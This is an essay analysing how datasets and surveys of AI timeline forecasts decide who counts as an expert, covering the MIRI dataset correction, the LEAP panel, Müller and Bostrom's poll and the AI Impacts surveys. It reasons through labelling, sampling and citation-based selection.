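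Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, calls the labelling procedure "quick and imprecise". It relied mostly on what a colleague she calls Paul knew about the fields and the people, with some help from Google. Paul did not think he had looked at the prediction dates before assigning the groups, but Grace says he probably already knew some of them. The labelling was not blind, because nobody had hidden the predictions from him.

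This matters most for the twelve people in the two smallest groups. Grace found it hard to distinguish futurists from people who merely comment on the future, and suspected that Paul's idea of a futurist might depend on how confident a person was about futuristic technology. Confident people tend to predict early dates, so if confidence influenced who was labelled a futurist, the labelling partly explains the futurists' early median. The AGI and AI groups are less affected because a person's research area is usually documented.

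Armstrong responded to the correction by sorting the predictions into the same four groups and counting the years between each prediction and the date it gave. The table combines his results with the medians from AI Impacts.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year, since 2000 | Armstrong: 10–25 years ahead | Armstrong: more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
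| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 or 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 41 | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong did not give group sizes, but his percentages fit 13 AGI researchers, 22 other AI researchers, 15 futurists and 8 others. These 58 predictions are too many for the period since 2000 alone, so his figures probably include earlier ones. One person can change a percentage a lot in groups this small. For example, each of the eight "others" accounts for 12.5 percentage points.

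The reported medians are also inconsistent. The futurists' median is 2030 on AI Impacts' page about the dataset and 2031 in its *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, a negligible difference. The median for "others" varies much more. AI Impacts gives it as 2101 when comparing the four groups but 2062 when comparing public statements with surveys, and does not explain the change. The 2062 figure may include predictions made before 2000, for which the "others" median was 2036. Either way, 2101 is not a firm estimate of what people outside the field expected.

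The difference between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is based on more people, and Grace reports that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. But the predictions since 2000 were made over at least twelve years, and AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers tended to make their predictions earlier in that period. If everyone expected AI 30 years after the day they were asked, people asked in 2001 would give a date ten years earlier than people asked in 2011.

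Armstrong's figures avoid this problem because they count years from the date of each statement. They still show a gap, with 7 of 13 AGI researchers (54%) and 6 of 22 other AI researchers (27%) predicting AI in 10 to 25 years. The timing of the statements therefore probably does not explain the whole gap. If the two groups had the same tendency, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The evidence for a difference is suggestive, and stronger evidence would require more forecasters than this collection contains.

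### Moving the AGI researchers

Many readers would want to merge the four groups back into two, and would then have to decide whether to count AGI researchers as experts. The arguments for and against are the same as for the hypothetical theorist of general AI.

If only the 16 other AI researchers count as experts, the expert median is 2051. The table also lets us put an upper limit on the median of the remaining 25 people, though not calculate it exactly. The median of all 41 predictions is 2042, so at least 21 of them are for 2042 or earlier. At most eight of those can come from the other AI researchers, since half of that group gave later dates. At least 13 must therefore come from the remaining 25 people, which puts their median at 2042 at the latest. The conclusion would be that experts expect human-level AI at least nine years later than non-experts do.

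If only the 13 AGI researchers count as experts, the expert median is 2033. At most 20 of the 41 predictions fall before 2042, and at least seven of those are from AGI researchers. So at most 13 of the other 28 people gave a date before 2042, and their median is 2042 or later. Under this classification, the median expert expects human-level AI at least nine years earlier than the median non-expert does.

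| Who counts as an expert | Experts' median | Median of everyone else | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other AI researchers only | 2051 | 2042 or earlier | Experts expect AI later |
| AGI researchers only | 2033 | 2042 or later | Experts expect AI earlier |
| Both | Between 2033 and 2051 | Between 2030 and 2101 | Undetermined |

These opposite results come from the same predictions and the same four groups. The last row is closest to the definition in the 2012 paper, because both kinds of researcher work in AI. For that row, we can't tell from the published medians which side gave earlier dates. Applying the definition strictly would also mean checking the futurists one by one, since any with a background in software would count as experts.

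Grace pointed out the same weakness in expert groups generally. "Expert" predictions usually come from a mixture of AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and she estimated that changing the mixture could shift the median by around two decades. Readers comparing experts' medians across collections therefore need to know whether the mixtures differ.

### What the correction changes

The correction removes the support for the claim that expert and non-expert dates are indistinguishable. In the regrouped data, the four groups' dates look fairly different. But AI Impacts also mentions a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, in which computer scientists and other academics held rather similar views. Whether groups differ seems to depend on which groups a compiler chooses, and AGI researchers are an unusual group.

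Neither the original comparison nor the regrouped one tested accuracy. Most of the predicted dates are still in the future, and a difference between two groups' dates does not show which group is closer to the truth. Similar dates would not have shown that experts know nothing, either. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged that the similar graphs did not preclude experts being more accurate.

Experts and laypeople could also agree because the laypeople listen to the experts. When a commenter on Armstrong's blog post raised this possibility, he thought it unlikely. He replied that if non-experts copied experts, the two groups should name the same years, but would have no reason to predict the same number of years ahead. This argument works only if the copying takes time. A journalist who repeats in 2010 a forecast that a researcher made in 2010 will name the same year and predict the same number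 of years ahead. The spreadsheet also apparently grouped some non-experts who relied on experts with the experts, so its graphs could not have shown whether copying explained the agreement.

Grace offered several reasons why AGI researchers might give earlier dates than other AI researchers. They might be too optimistic about their own projects, as people often are. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join the field, which she thought must explain some of the gap. Or AGI researchers might be better informed about what is coming because they are close to the work. Their forecasts would deserve extra weight if they were better informed, but would need correcting towards later dates if they were too optimistic. Grace looked for signs of each explanation in the shapes of the groups' curves, but found that all of them would produce roughly the curves she had.

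Several other findings of the 2012 paper do not depend on the expert column. The 95 predictions vary widely regardless of who made them. The argument about feedback concerns the task of forecasting AI, so it does not require expert labels. Armstrong also found that a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead persisted in every group except the "others", though he described the data as incredibly sparse.

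### Reprints and citations

The claim had spread to two more publications before Grace publicly corrected it in May 2016, although AI Impacts had noted its doubts by June 2015. The 2014 journal article reported no evidence of a difference between expert and non-expert predictions. Springer then reprinted the original paper in a book, as Armstrong and Sotala (2015), *How we're predicting AI–or failing to*. The reprint's catalogue entry still has the abstract with the word "indistinguishable" and does not mention the error.

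A reader who finds the paper through a library catalogue may never learn of the problem, because the correction is a blog post on another organisation's website. The paper can still be cited for its classification of prediction methods and its argument about feedback, which the problem doesn't affect. Anyone who cites it for the comparison of experts with non-experts should also cite Grace's correction.

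## Does an employer or a field show that someone is an expert?

When Grace checked the labels in the MIRI dataset, she asked whether each person had ever worked in artificial intelligence. Many compilers use a similar test, because a forecaster's employer and field are usually public and quick to look up. These details suggest what the forecaster can see at work and what they have studied.

### What an employer shows

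Staff at a leading AI laboratory can use new models months before the public. They may also know which training runs failed and how much computing power the company has ordered for next year. Some of them will practically know the answer to a question such as what the best benchmark score will be by next spring.

That knowledge doesn't always reach the dataset. Murphy and colleagues report that several members of LEAP declined to answer certain questions because they had inside information. The organisers had to allow for this when they removed careless respondents, since people who skip questions also finish quickly. The dataset may therefore lack insiders' forecasts on the questions where their access would have helped most.

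Many other employees have no such access, and a job title can help identify them. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and asked for both employer and job title. Seven of the 164 people who completed the survey had jobs in areas such as human resources, sales and journalism. The researchers treated these seven as non-experts and discarded their answers. If they had known only each person's employer, they could have counted a recruiter at an AI company as an expert.

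Lists of employers also miss people who work for themselves. LEAP's organisers found most of their experts through companies, think tanks, publications and economics events. Experts could recommend others, but a recommended independent researcher who wasn't eligible for an existing list generally needed more than 1,000 academic citations. The hypothetical theorist of general AI, known only to a small community, might well have had too few.

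People change jobs, so a dataset should record the affiliation each forecaster held when making the prediction. Suppose a university lecturer predicted in 2016 that human-level AI would arrive by 2030, and an AI company hired her in 2021, partly because of that view. A compiler who looks her up in 2026 will record her as a company employee. If many people followed the same path, the dataset would show AI company employees predicting early dates in 2016, although none of them worked for an AI company then.

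Grace's question about whether someone had ever worked in AI suits a definition of expertise based on experience, which people keep when they leave a job, but not one based on access to unreleased systems. Former laboratory employees lose that access when they leave, and what they remember quickly goes out of date.

A job at an AI company also brings a commercial interest, since employees may own shares and the company's value depends partly on how much investors expect from AI. This interest is hard to separate from inside knowledge. For example, LEAP asked its panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that his company was close to solving one, perhaps within a year and a half. Panel members who thought success likely often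 cited his remark as strong evidence. Those who thought it unlikely mostly ignored or dismissed it, and one wrote of "corporate spokespeople with vested interests".

Affiliation can also be a clue to someone's outlook. LEAP's organisers recorded whether experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement about doing the most good, parts of which focus on the risks of AI. They counted people whose employers had received funding from the movement, even if those people had never endorsed it. By this broad measure, 14% of those invited had ties, compared with 28% of those who replied. Giving these respondents less weight made no meaningful difference to the overall forecasts, which the organisers could check only because they had recorded the ties.

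### How LEAP sorted its experts

LEAP divides its experts into four categories. The organisers chose people for the computer science and economics lists mainly by their publications and academic standing, and for the industry and policy lists mainly by their employers.

| Category | Main sources of the people invited | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Authors of influential AI papers, professors | 76 |
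| Economics | Authors on technology and growth, prominent economists, people at events on the economics of AI | 68 |
| Industry | Contributors to leading AI models, technical staff at well-funded AI companies | 76 |
| Policy | Research staff at think tanks that work on AI | 119 |

For the industry list, the organisers made two rankings of AI developers, one by the computing power they had used to train their models and one by their models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They then invited people the developers had publicly credited with work on the models, preferring core contributors where a paper named them.

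The organisers added technical staff from AI companies that had raised at least $500 million, choosing people at random within each company. This second group included staff from firms such as Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Anduril, a defence company. Both use AI but don't build leading language models. The organisers wanted 550 people for this group but could identify only 370. They used the financial database Crunchbase, which had no contact details for staff at three of the ten best-funded companies. A list of this kind over-represents companies that are open about who works for them.

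For policy, the organisers merged two published lists of think tanks to get 62 institutions or teams. They chose five researchers at random from each, or fewer if five weren't available. At general-purpose think tanks, they considered only AI teams or staff with relevant expertise. The category includes people from Epoch AI, which collects data on trends in AI, and from AI Now, a prominent critic of the large technology companies. Knowing that someone works in AI policy therefore gives little idea of what they think about AI.

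Experts stated their main affiliation when they enrolled, and the organisers then moved anyone whose current job belonged in a different category. For example, someone they had found through a well-cited computer science paper would move to industry if they now worked at a leading AI laboratory. This rule prevents the common error of labelling people by the job they had when they became well known. But LEAP will run for at least three years, and the organisers would need to ask about affiliations again to keep the labels accurate for people who change jobs.

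The rule also gives a person's employer priority over their field, which makes the industry and computer science categories more alike. Of the 76 industry respondents, 35 had come from the computer science lists, recommendations or other categories. The industry respondents with available data had a median of 9,100 academic citations, compared with 7,100 for the computer scientists. Many people in the industry category are evidently researchers who could have been in the computer science category with a different job.

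### Company staff and company leaders

Murphy and colleagues then tested whether forecasters in the four categories made different predictions. They compared all six pairs of categories on each of 68 forecasts for which it was clear whether a higher or a lower answer meant faster AI progress. Of these 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce about 20. The comparisons overlap because many concern the same question at different dates, so the extra 12 are weak evidence of real differences.

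Murphy and colleagues concluded that the four groups largely expect similar futures. They said this casts doubt on the popular beliefs that economists are sceptical about AI progress and that employees of AI companies are especially optimistic. They also acknowledged that small groups make differences harder to detect.

The result is even less informative about the people with the best access. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff at top laboratories, a group somewhat broader than these five companies, made up 18% of the experts invited but 8% of those who replied.

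The industry category could easily hide a difference between people at the five leading companies and other experts. One LEAP question described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI can, for example, outcompete any human software engineer and compress years of research into days or weeks. The average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. Suppose the 20 people at the leading companies had given it 40% on average, while everyone else gave it 23%. By a rough calculation, the industry average would be only about 27%. LEAP's experts disagreed so widely on this question that a comparison between industry and economics would miss the difference more than half the time.

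The heads of AI companies have predicted much faster progress than the LEAP panel has. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. He later said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% by the end of 2030.

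Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders as expecting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but they also quote Hassabis saying in August 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, which means 2030 to 2035. They concede that the leaders' claims and LEAP's questions aren't directly comparable. Panel members answered fixed questions with detailed definitions, while the leaders chose what to predict, when and in what words.

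Even so, the contrast shows a risk in sorting forecasters by employer. An employer column would put Amodei and a junior engineer at Anthropic in the same category. A collection of statements will come mostly from chief executives, because journalists quote them, whereas a random sample of staff will include almost none. Two people compiling datasets could therefore both label their forecasters "AI company employees" and reach opposite conclusions about whether such people expect rapid progress.

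Leaders may expect faster progress because they know more than their staff, because they have more to gain from excitement about AI, or because people who expected rapid progress founded the AI companies. A dataset that records each person's role as well as their employer would at least show whether engineers agree with the people who run their companies. LEAP's published results don't show this, because they combine engineers at leading laboratories with the rest of the industry category.

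### What a field shows

People usually change fields less often than employers, but field names can be very broad. "Computer science" includes people who design databases or study encryption and have no special knowledge of AI. Even "AI research" is broad, since the citation search behind LEAP's computer science list included topics from reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, to machine learning for finding mineral deposits. LEAP's economics list also included members of a panel of prominent economists from every part of the discipline, some of whom may never have studied technology.

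A narrower label such as "AGI researcher" is more relevant to the question of when human-level AI will arrive, but it also partly selects for people who already expect it soon, as Grace suspected of the AGI researchers in the MIRI dataset. Imagine 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 300 expect human-level AI within 25 years. If 20% of those 300 go into AGI research, along with 2% of the other 700, the field will have 74 members. Of these, 60 (81%) will expect human-level AI within 25 years, compared with 26% of the researchers who stayed out, even though nobody has learned anything from working on AGI.

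The 2018 conference survey found a gap of this kind. It covered two large general conferences on machine learning and AI, and a joint conference on human-level AI that included the annual AGI conference. People at the human-level AI event gave earlier dates and expressed less uncertainty in all five scenarios, after the researchers controlled for job, region and gender. No other job type, from graduate students to executives, gave median dates that differed significantly from those of company founders, but there were so few people in each job that the survey could have missed moderate differences.

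Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, without using the term AGI. The gap between conferences therefore didn't arise because the two communities define AGI differently. It could still reflect either better information among one conference's attendees or the beliefs that led them to attend.

### The dispute over Müller and Bostrom's poll

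The influence of AGI conferences matters most for the poll in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which they presented as a survey of expert opinion. Its respondents came from four groups: participants in AGI conferences, participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and highly cited AI researchers. Based on the response rates in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, the AGI group made up about a fifth of the people invited, but it provided 42% of the replies.

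The table gives each group's median answers. The dates are from AI Impacts unless noted, and the probabilities are from the poll's results page on the website of PT-AI, the conference on the philosophy and theory of AI.

| Group | 50% chance of human-level AI by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that |
|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 2040 | 90% |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 2048 | 60% |
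| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 2050 | 55% |
| Highly cited researchers | 2050 (Muehlhauser) or 2040 (AI Impacts) | 50% |
| Everyone | 2040 | 75% |

AI Impacts and Muehlhauser give different median dates for the highly cited researchers. Muehlhauser's 2050 is more likely to be right, because AI Impacts lists the same dates for this group as for all respondents combined, at 10%, 50% and 90% chance, which suggests a copying error. If so, the poll's headline date of 2040 matched the AGI group's median but was ten years earlier than the highly cited researchers' median. The groups disagreed even more about what would happen after human-level AI.

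Bostrom drew on the poll in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of AI far more capable than people. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, criticized the book in MIT Technology Review for relying on such surveys. According to his article's subtitle, few of "the people who should really know" saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Etzioni's evidence was his March 2016 survey of AAAI Fellows, nearly all of whom answered "more than 25 years" or "never" when asked when superintelligence would arrive. He described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and took the answers to mean that the Fellows were not worried. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI gives the title of Fellow for significant and sustained contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years, which is a much more demanding condition than attending a conference.

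In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had never asked about a threat. Russell had taken part in the survey and chosen "more than 25 years", although he was publicly concerned about the risks. Bostrom also thought that superintelligence might take longer than his own respondents expected. People can believe that a danger is decades away and still want to prepare for it.

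Müller and Bostrom, by contrast, had asked whether human-level AI would be good or bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that more than half of the highly cited researchers who replied saw at least a 15% chance that it would be bad or catastrophic. They also argued that the dates forecast in the two surveys were consistent. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50%, so most of them would presumably have expected superintelligence to take longer.

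The poll's figures support this last argument and reveal a further problem with Etzioni's survey. The AGI group's median answers were a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, then a 15% chance of superintelligence within two years of that and a 90% chance within 30. In March 2016, someone who gave these answers would have thought superintelligence unlikely before 2041, and would also have chosen "more than 25 years". Etzioni's categories were so broad that a typical AGI conference participant and a typical Fellow could have given the same answer. His survey therefore couldn't show whether the conference participants had distorted the poll.

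Dafoe and Russell did not settle that question either. They defended the poll by pointing to its highly cited researchers and did not discuss the conference groups. Only 29 of the 100 highly cited researchers had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. Etzioni's short response in November 2016 described his data as unique and did not resolve the details of the disagreement. The objection to the sample still holds for the headline date. Anyone who wants the opinion of leading AI researchers should quote the median for the highly cited group, note how few of them replied, and leave out the combined figure.

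### Whose field is an economic question?

Some questions about AI belong to several fields. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, divide the subject into three questions: how capable AI will become, what capable AI would do to the economy, and how governments should respond. They chose economists as their main group because they considered economists best placed to forecast economic outcomes.

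Of the 69 economists in the final sample, 24 worked on AI and 43 on growth and technological change more broadly. The other two came from a list of especially well-known economists, including Nobel prize winners. The 52 "AI experts" were a mix of research and engineering staff from AI companies and people who worked on AI policy at American think tanks and similar bodies. This makes it hard to say what they were experts in, since a policy researcher may know no more than an economist about how to train a model. The two samples total 121 people, out of 4,866 experts the researchers contacted.

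All the participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They forecast economic growth overall and also under each scenario, which separates their views on AI from their views on the economy. These are the median forecasts of annual growth in US GDP for 2045 to 2049:

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
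| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The gap between economists and AI experts is much wider in the last column, even though everyone was assuming the same advances in AI. An economy doubles in about 20 years at 3.5% annual growth, compared with about 13 years at 5.3%. The two groups seem to disagree about how much an economy can gain from very capable machines. Economists know more about the history of growth and how slowly businesses adopt new technology, and many of them cited such delays when explaining their forecasts. AI experts could reply that history is a poor guide because machines able to do most human work have no precedent.

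Karger and colleagues emphasise that differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group. They also found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they held different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. In a simplified example, growth is 2.4% without rapid AI progress and 3.5% with it, and the chance of rapid progress is 14%, the average economist's estimate. Expected growth is then about 2.55%. Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28% raises expected growth to 2.7%. Keeping the chance at 14% but using the AI experts' estimate of 5.3% growth under rapid progress raises it to 2.8%.

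This finding supports giving economists more weight on growth, because the main source of disagreement is in their field. It doesn't show that their forecasts are right or give a reason to prefer them on how capable AI will become. Someone compiling a dataset could take the chance of each scenario from people who build AI systems and the growth forecasts from economists. The third question, what governments should do, also involves values. About 14% of the economists supported a job guarantee. Economists can claim expertise on how one would affect employment, but not on how much society should be willing to pay for it.

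Anyone who answers all three questions is likely to be outside their own field on at least one. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's 2019 paper "Epistemic Trespassing" describes experts who pass judgement on another field without the evidence or skills that its own experts have. Ballantyne argues that these trespassers are prone to overconfidence, because competence in one subject doesn't help people notice what they are missing in another. Many important questions draw on several fields, so trespassing is common, and he concludes that experts should often be much less confident than they are.

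One reply is that anyone who forecasts human-level AI has to trespass, because no field covers both the technology and its effects. If cautious experts kept quiet, the least cautious would make all the predictions. Some skills also carry over between fields, such as knowing how often similar forecasts have failed. These points justify making a forecast, but they don't answer Ballantyne's point about confidence. Someone forecasting outside their field can acknowledge that by giving a wider range.

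We can roughly check whether people do this using the forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected. Participants gave low, central and high figures for growth. For 2045 to 2049 with rapid AI progress, the economists' typical range was 1.0% to 7.0%, a width of 6 percentage points. The AI experts' range was slightly wider, at 7 points. The general public, with the least training in either subject, gave the narrowest range, at 4.6 points.

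## Does a publication record show that someone is an expert?

A publication record is easier to check than an employer or a field. If a compiler defines experts as people who had a paper at a leading AI conference last year, anyone can draw up nearly the same list from the conference programmes, without judging whether each person deserves the label. If Armstrong and Sotala had used such a rule in 2012, readers could have checked each label by looking up the forecaster's papers.

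The rule also relies on the judgement of the researchers who review conference papers. Reviewers assess only the paper, so a conference can accept one on a faster way to train image classifiers without anyone checking what its author knows about when human-level AI might arrive.

### The AI Impacts surveys

For the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, the organisers contacted people who had published at either of two machine learning conferences in 2015, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. The table shows how the rule for inclusion has changed since then. The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

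| Survey round | Who was eligible | People contacted | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NIPS or ICML in 2015 | 1,634 | 352 (22%) |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 | About 4,300 | 738 (17%) |
| 2023 | Authors at any of six venues in 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) |
| 2024 | Authors at the same six venues in 2023 | 19,874 | 1,580 (8%) |

The 2022 round covered only half of the authors because the organisers shared the addresses with another survey team. A random half should hold much the same views as the whole, so this only made the sample smaller. The switch from two venues to six in 2023, which could have mattered more, made little difference to the main result, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Authors from the two original conferences and the four new venues differed by only about three months in when they expected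 high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the surveys' term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

All six venues cover machine learning or AI in general, so researchers who publish only at specialist conferences are not eligible, even if their specialty is important to current AI. A separate 2022 survey of researchers at conferences on computational linguistics, the study of how computers process language, had a target population of 6,323. AI Impacts would have missed any of them who had not also published at one of the six venues.

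The rule is broad in other ways. One paper is enough to qualify, and a student who ran some of the experiments counts as well as the professor who designed them. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years.

The organisers describe the respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". They warn that AI researchers may lack general forecasting skills or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. They still think these researchers are among the people best placed to make educated guesses, because they are familiar with the technology.

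One result from the 2023 survey supports the warning. The organisers randomly split respondents into two groups, asking one how likely HLMI was within certain numbers of years and the other how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years, and the second group's after 17. The groups had the same publication records on average, so the wording alone changed the estimate by 17 years. People who had studied the question closely would probably have been less affected by the wording.

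Other surveys use an even looser publication rule. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a report on the Romanian technology site Playtech. The papers could be preprints, which authors can post online without peer review. About 22% of respondents said that AGI already existed, whereas the median respondent in AI Impacts' 2024 round gave 2042 as the year when HLMI would be 50% likely. The surveys used different definitions and took place almost two years apart, so the contrast doesn't show the effect of the looser rule. But if a compiler described both groups as "published AI researchers", readers couldn't tell that the standards differed.

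### LEAP's search for computer scientists

The organisers of LEAP wanted the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. For the computer science category, they relied heavily on citations, which are references to a researcher's work in later publications. Murphy and colleagues describe the search in enough detail for someone else to repeat it:

1. The organisers searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for papers on any of 42 topics in AI that had appeared in 2012 or later.
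2. They dropped papers with fewer than 30 citations.
3. They divided each remaining paper's citations by its age in years, treating papers less than six months old as six months old.
4. They added up these yearly figures for each author.
5. They invited the 200 authors with the most citations in total, and then the 100 early-career and mid-career authors with the most citations per year.

The last step uses both total citations and citations per year because the two measures favour different people. Suppose one researcher's only paper is 12 years old and has 12,000 citations, and another's is two years old and has 2,000. Both researchers average 1,000 citations a year, but the first has six times as many in total.

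The six-month minimum in step 3 prevents very new papers from distorting the yearly figures. Without it, a paper with 30 citations in its first month would have a rate of 360 a year. Treating the paper as six months old reduces the rate to 60.

The organisers estimated each author's career stage from the date of their first publication. Authors who had first published within the previous six years counted as early-career, those who had first published seven to twelve years earlier as mid-career, and everyone else as senior. When the organisers needed more people, they extended the two lists to 250 and 200 authors and added 75 senior authors.

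Even early-career researchers need time to collect citations, so the organisers also looked for younger people through conference reviews. They took papers that NeurIPS had accepted between 2021 and 2024 and ICLR between 2021 and 2025, and gave each one a score:

score = sum of (rating × confidence) ÷ N^0.9

Each reviewer rates a paper and states how confident they are in the rating, and N is the number of reviews. Dividing by N would give a simple average, while dividing by the slightly smaller N^0.9 favors papers with more reviews. If every reviewer gives a rating of 8 with a confidence of 4, a paper with three reviews scores 35.7 and a paper with five scores 37.6.

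The organisers then invited the first author of each top-scoring paper, or the next author if they couldn't find contact details for the first. They chose more people from recent conferences than from earlier ones.

The score partly measures how confident the reviewers were. A rating of 6 with a confidence of 5 contributes 30 points, but a rating of 8 with a confidence of 3 contributes 24. A paper on a familiar subject can therefore outscore a higher-rated paper on a subject that few reviewers know well.

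### How the wrong people can get in

The 42 topics include finding mineral deposits, forecasting solar radiation, warning of earthquakes and using AI in service industries. OpenAlex gives each paper three topics, and the organisers accepted a match on any of them. A geologist who used machine learning to look for copper could appear in the search results because of a paper's third topic.

LEAP's stated target is computer scientists who research AI, so the geologist would be a false positive, labeled an expert without meeting that definition.

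The citation ranking removes most people like this. The organisers first selected 300 computer scientists through OpenAlex, and the roughly two-thirds with available data had a median of 137,732 citations. Few people who apply machine learning to mining will have nearly that many. Medical imaging, also on the topic list, is a much larger field, so its leading researchers are more likely to be included. The list of early-career and mid-career authors probably requires fewer citations, since its members have had less time to accumulate them.

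Co-authorship is a more likely source of false positives at the very top. The published procedure adds up citations by author without dividing each paper's citations among its co-authors. If 40 people write a paper that earns 100,000 citations, each is credited with all 100,000, whether they led the work or prepared data for a single experiment.

The group's other statistics suggest that a few very popular papers account for many of its citations. Its median h-index was 55, which means 55 papers with at least 55 citations each and requires only 3,025 citations in total. If a researcher with that h-index had 137,732 citations, most of them would almost certainly come from a few dozen papers at most. Having worked on a famous paper shows some familiarity with AI, but a citation total doesn't measure how much of the work a person did.

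The people who joined the panel also differ from those at the top of the list, so calling them the most cited people in AI would describe who was invited rather than who responded. The computer science respondents had a median of 7,100 citations, about a twentieth of the median for the first OpenAlex selection, partly because LEAP also recruited young conference authors.

### How experts get left out

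Surveys that find AI researchers through lists of authors miss those who don't publish. This problem is growing. Portfolio reports that leading AI companies have published less and less in recent years at the six venues AI Impacts uses. The survey's organisers therefore think the 2024 results probably under-represent researchers at these companies, but they don't appear to have estimated by how much.

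Industry researchers who do publish are also less likely to reply to surveys. In random samples of respondents and non-respondents to the 2023 survey, people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents.

Together, the two effects can greatly reduce industry's share of respondents. Suppose that 200 out of every 1,000 AI researchers work in industry and the rest are academics. If half of the academics and a quarter of the industry researchers publish at one of the six venues in a given year, 400 academics and 50 industry researchers are eligible for the survey. If 16% of these academics and 10% of these industry researchers reply, the respondents are 64 academics and 5 industry researchers. Industry's share falls from 20% of all researchers to 11% of those eligible and 7% of those who respond. The reply rates are invented, but the ratio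 of the industry rate to the academic rate is close to the 61% in the 2023 survey.

Leaving out company researchers could change the results if their views differ from those of academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI could speed up its own development explosively. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the difference among researchers generally, but they suggest that a survey without company researchers would give too little weight to fast scenarios.

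Expert surveys may also be biased in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that they may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Nobody has measured both effects in the same survey, so it isn't clear whether together they make the published dates too early or too late.

Publication records can also miss people who are new to the field. Someone who moved from physics to AI in early 2023 and published their first conference paper in 2024 would not have been eligible for AI Impacts' 2024 round, which covered papers from 2023. LEAP's citation lists take even longer to include such people, since papers need 30 citations before they count. AI Impacts' rule can also exclude experienced people. A pioneer who now runs a laboratory and published nothing at the six venues in 2023 would have been ineligible,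 although one of their doctoral students with a single paper there that year could have taken part.

LEAP's conference list excludes papers from the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, so it leaves out researchers whose knowledge is especially relevant to forecasting. People who build benchmarks know how hard the remaining problems are, and several of LEAP's questions are about the scores AI systems will achieve. These researchers could still join the panel by another route, such as the citation lists.

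A citation search also depends on the database matching papers to the right people. Many researchers share a name, and some publish under more than one. If a database merges the records of two people called Wei Zhang, their combined citations could put the merged record near the top of the ranking. If it splits one person's papers between two records, each record may have too few citations to qualify.

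A merged record could also assign someone to the wrong career stage in a search like LEAP's. If a researcher who first published in 2021 shares a record with a chemist who first published in 1998, the search would classify the researcher as senior and leave them off the early-career list. People compiling a list can catch many of these errors by checking each person's own website, which is feasible for 300 people but would take far longer for 20,000.

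### Do senior researchers give different dates?

The evidence so far suggests that choosing one paper rather than 100,000 citations as the threshold for expertise has a modest effect on the results. The effect would be large if highly cited researchers predicted very different dates from other authors.

The 2023 survey divided respondents into four groups by citation count, and did the same for time in the field. Neither had a statistically significant effect on forecasts for HLMI, but the citation comparison used only 229 people. A comparison of about 1,600 people in the same survey found that those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. A gap that large between the most and least cited researchers would have been much easier to miss with only 229 people.

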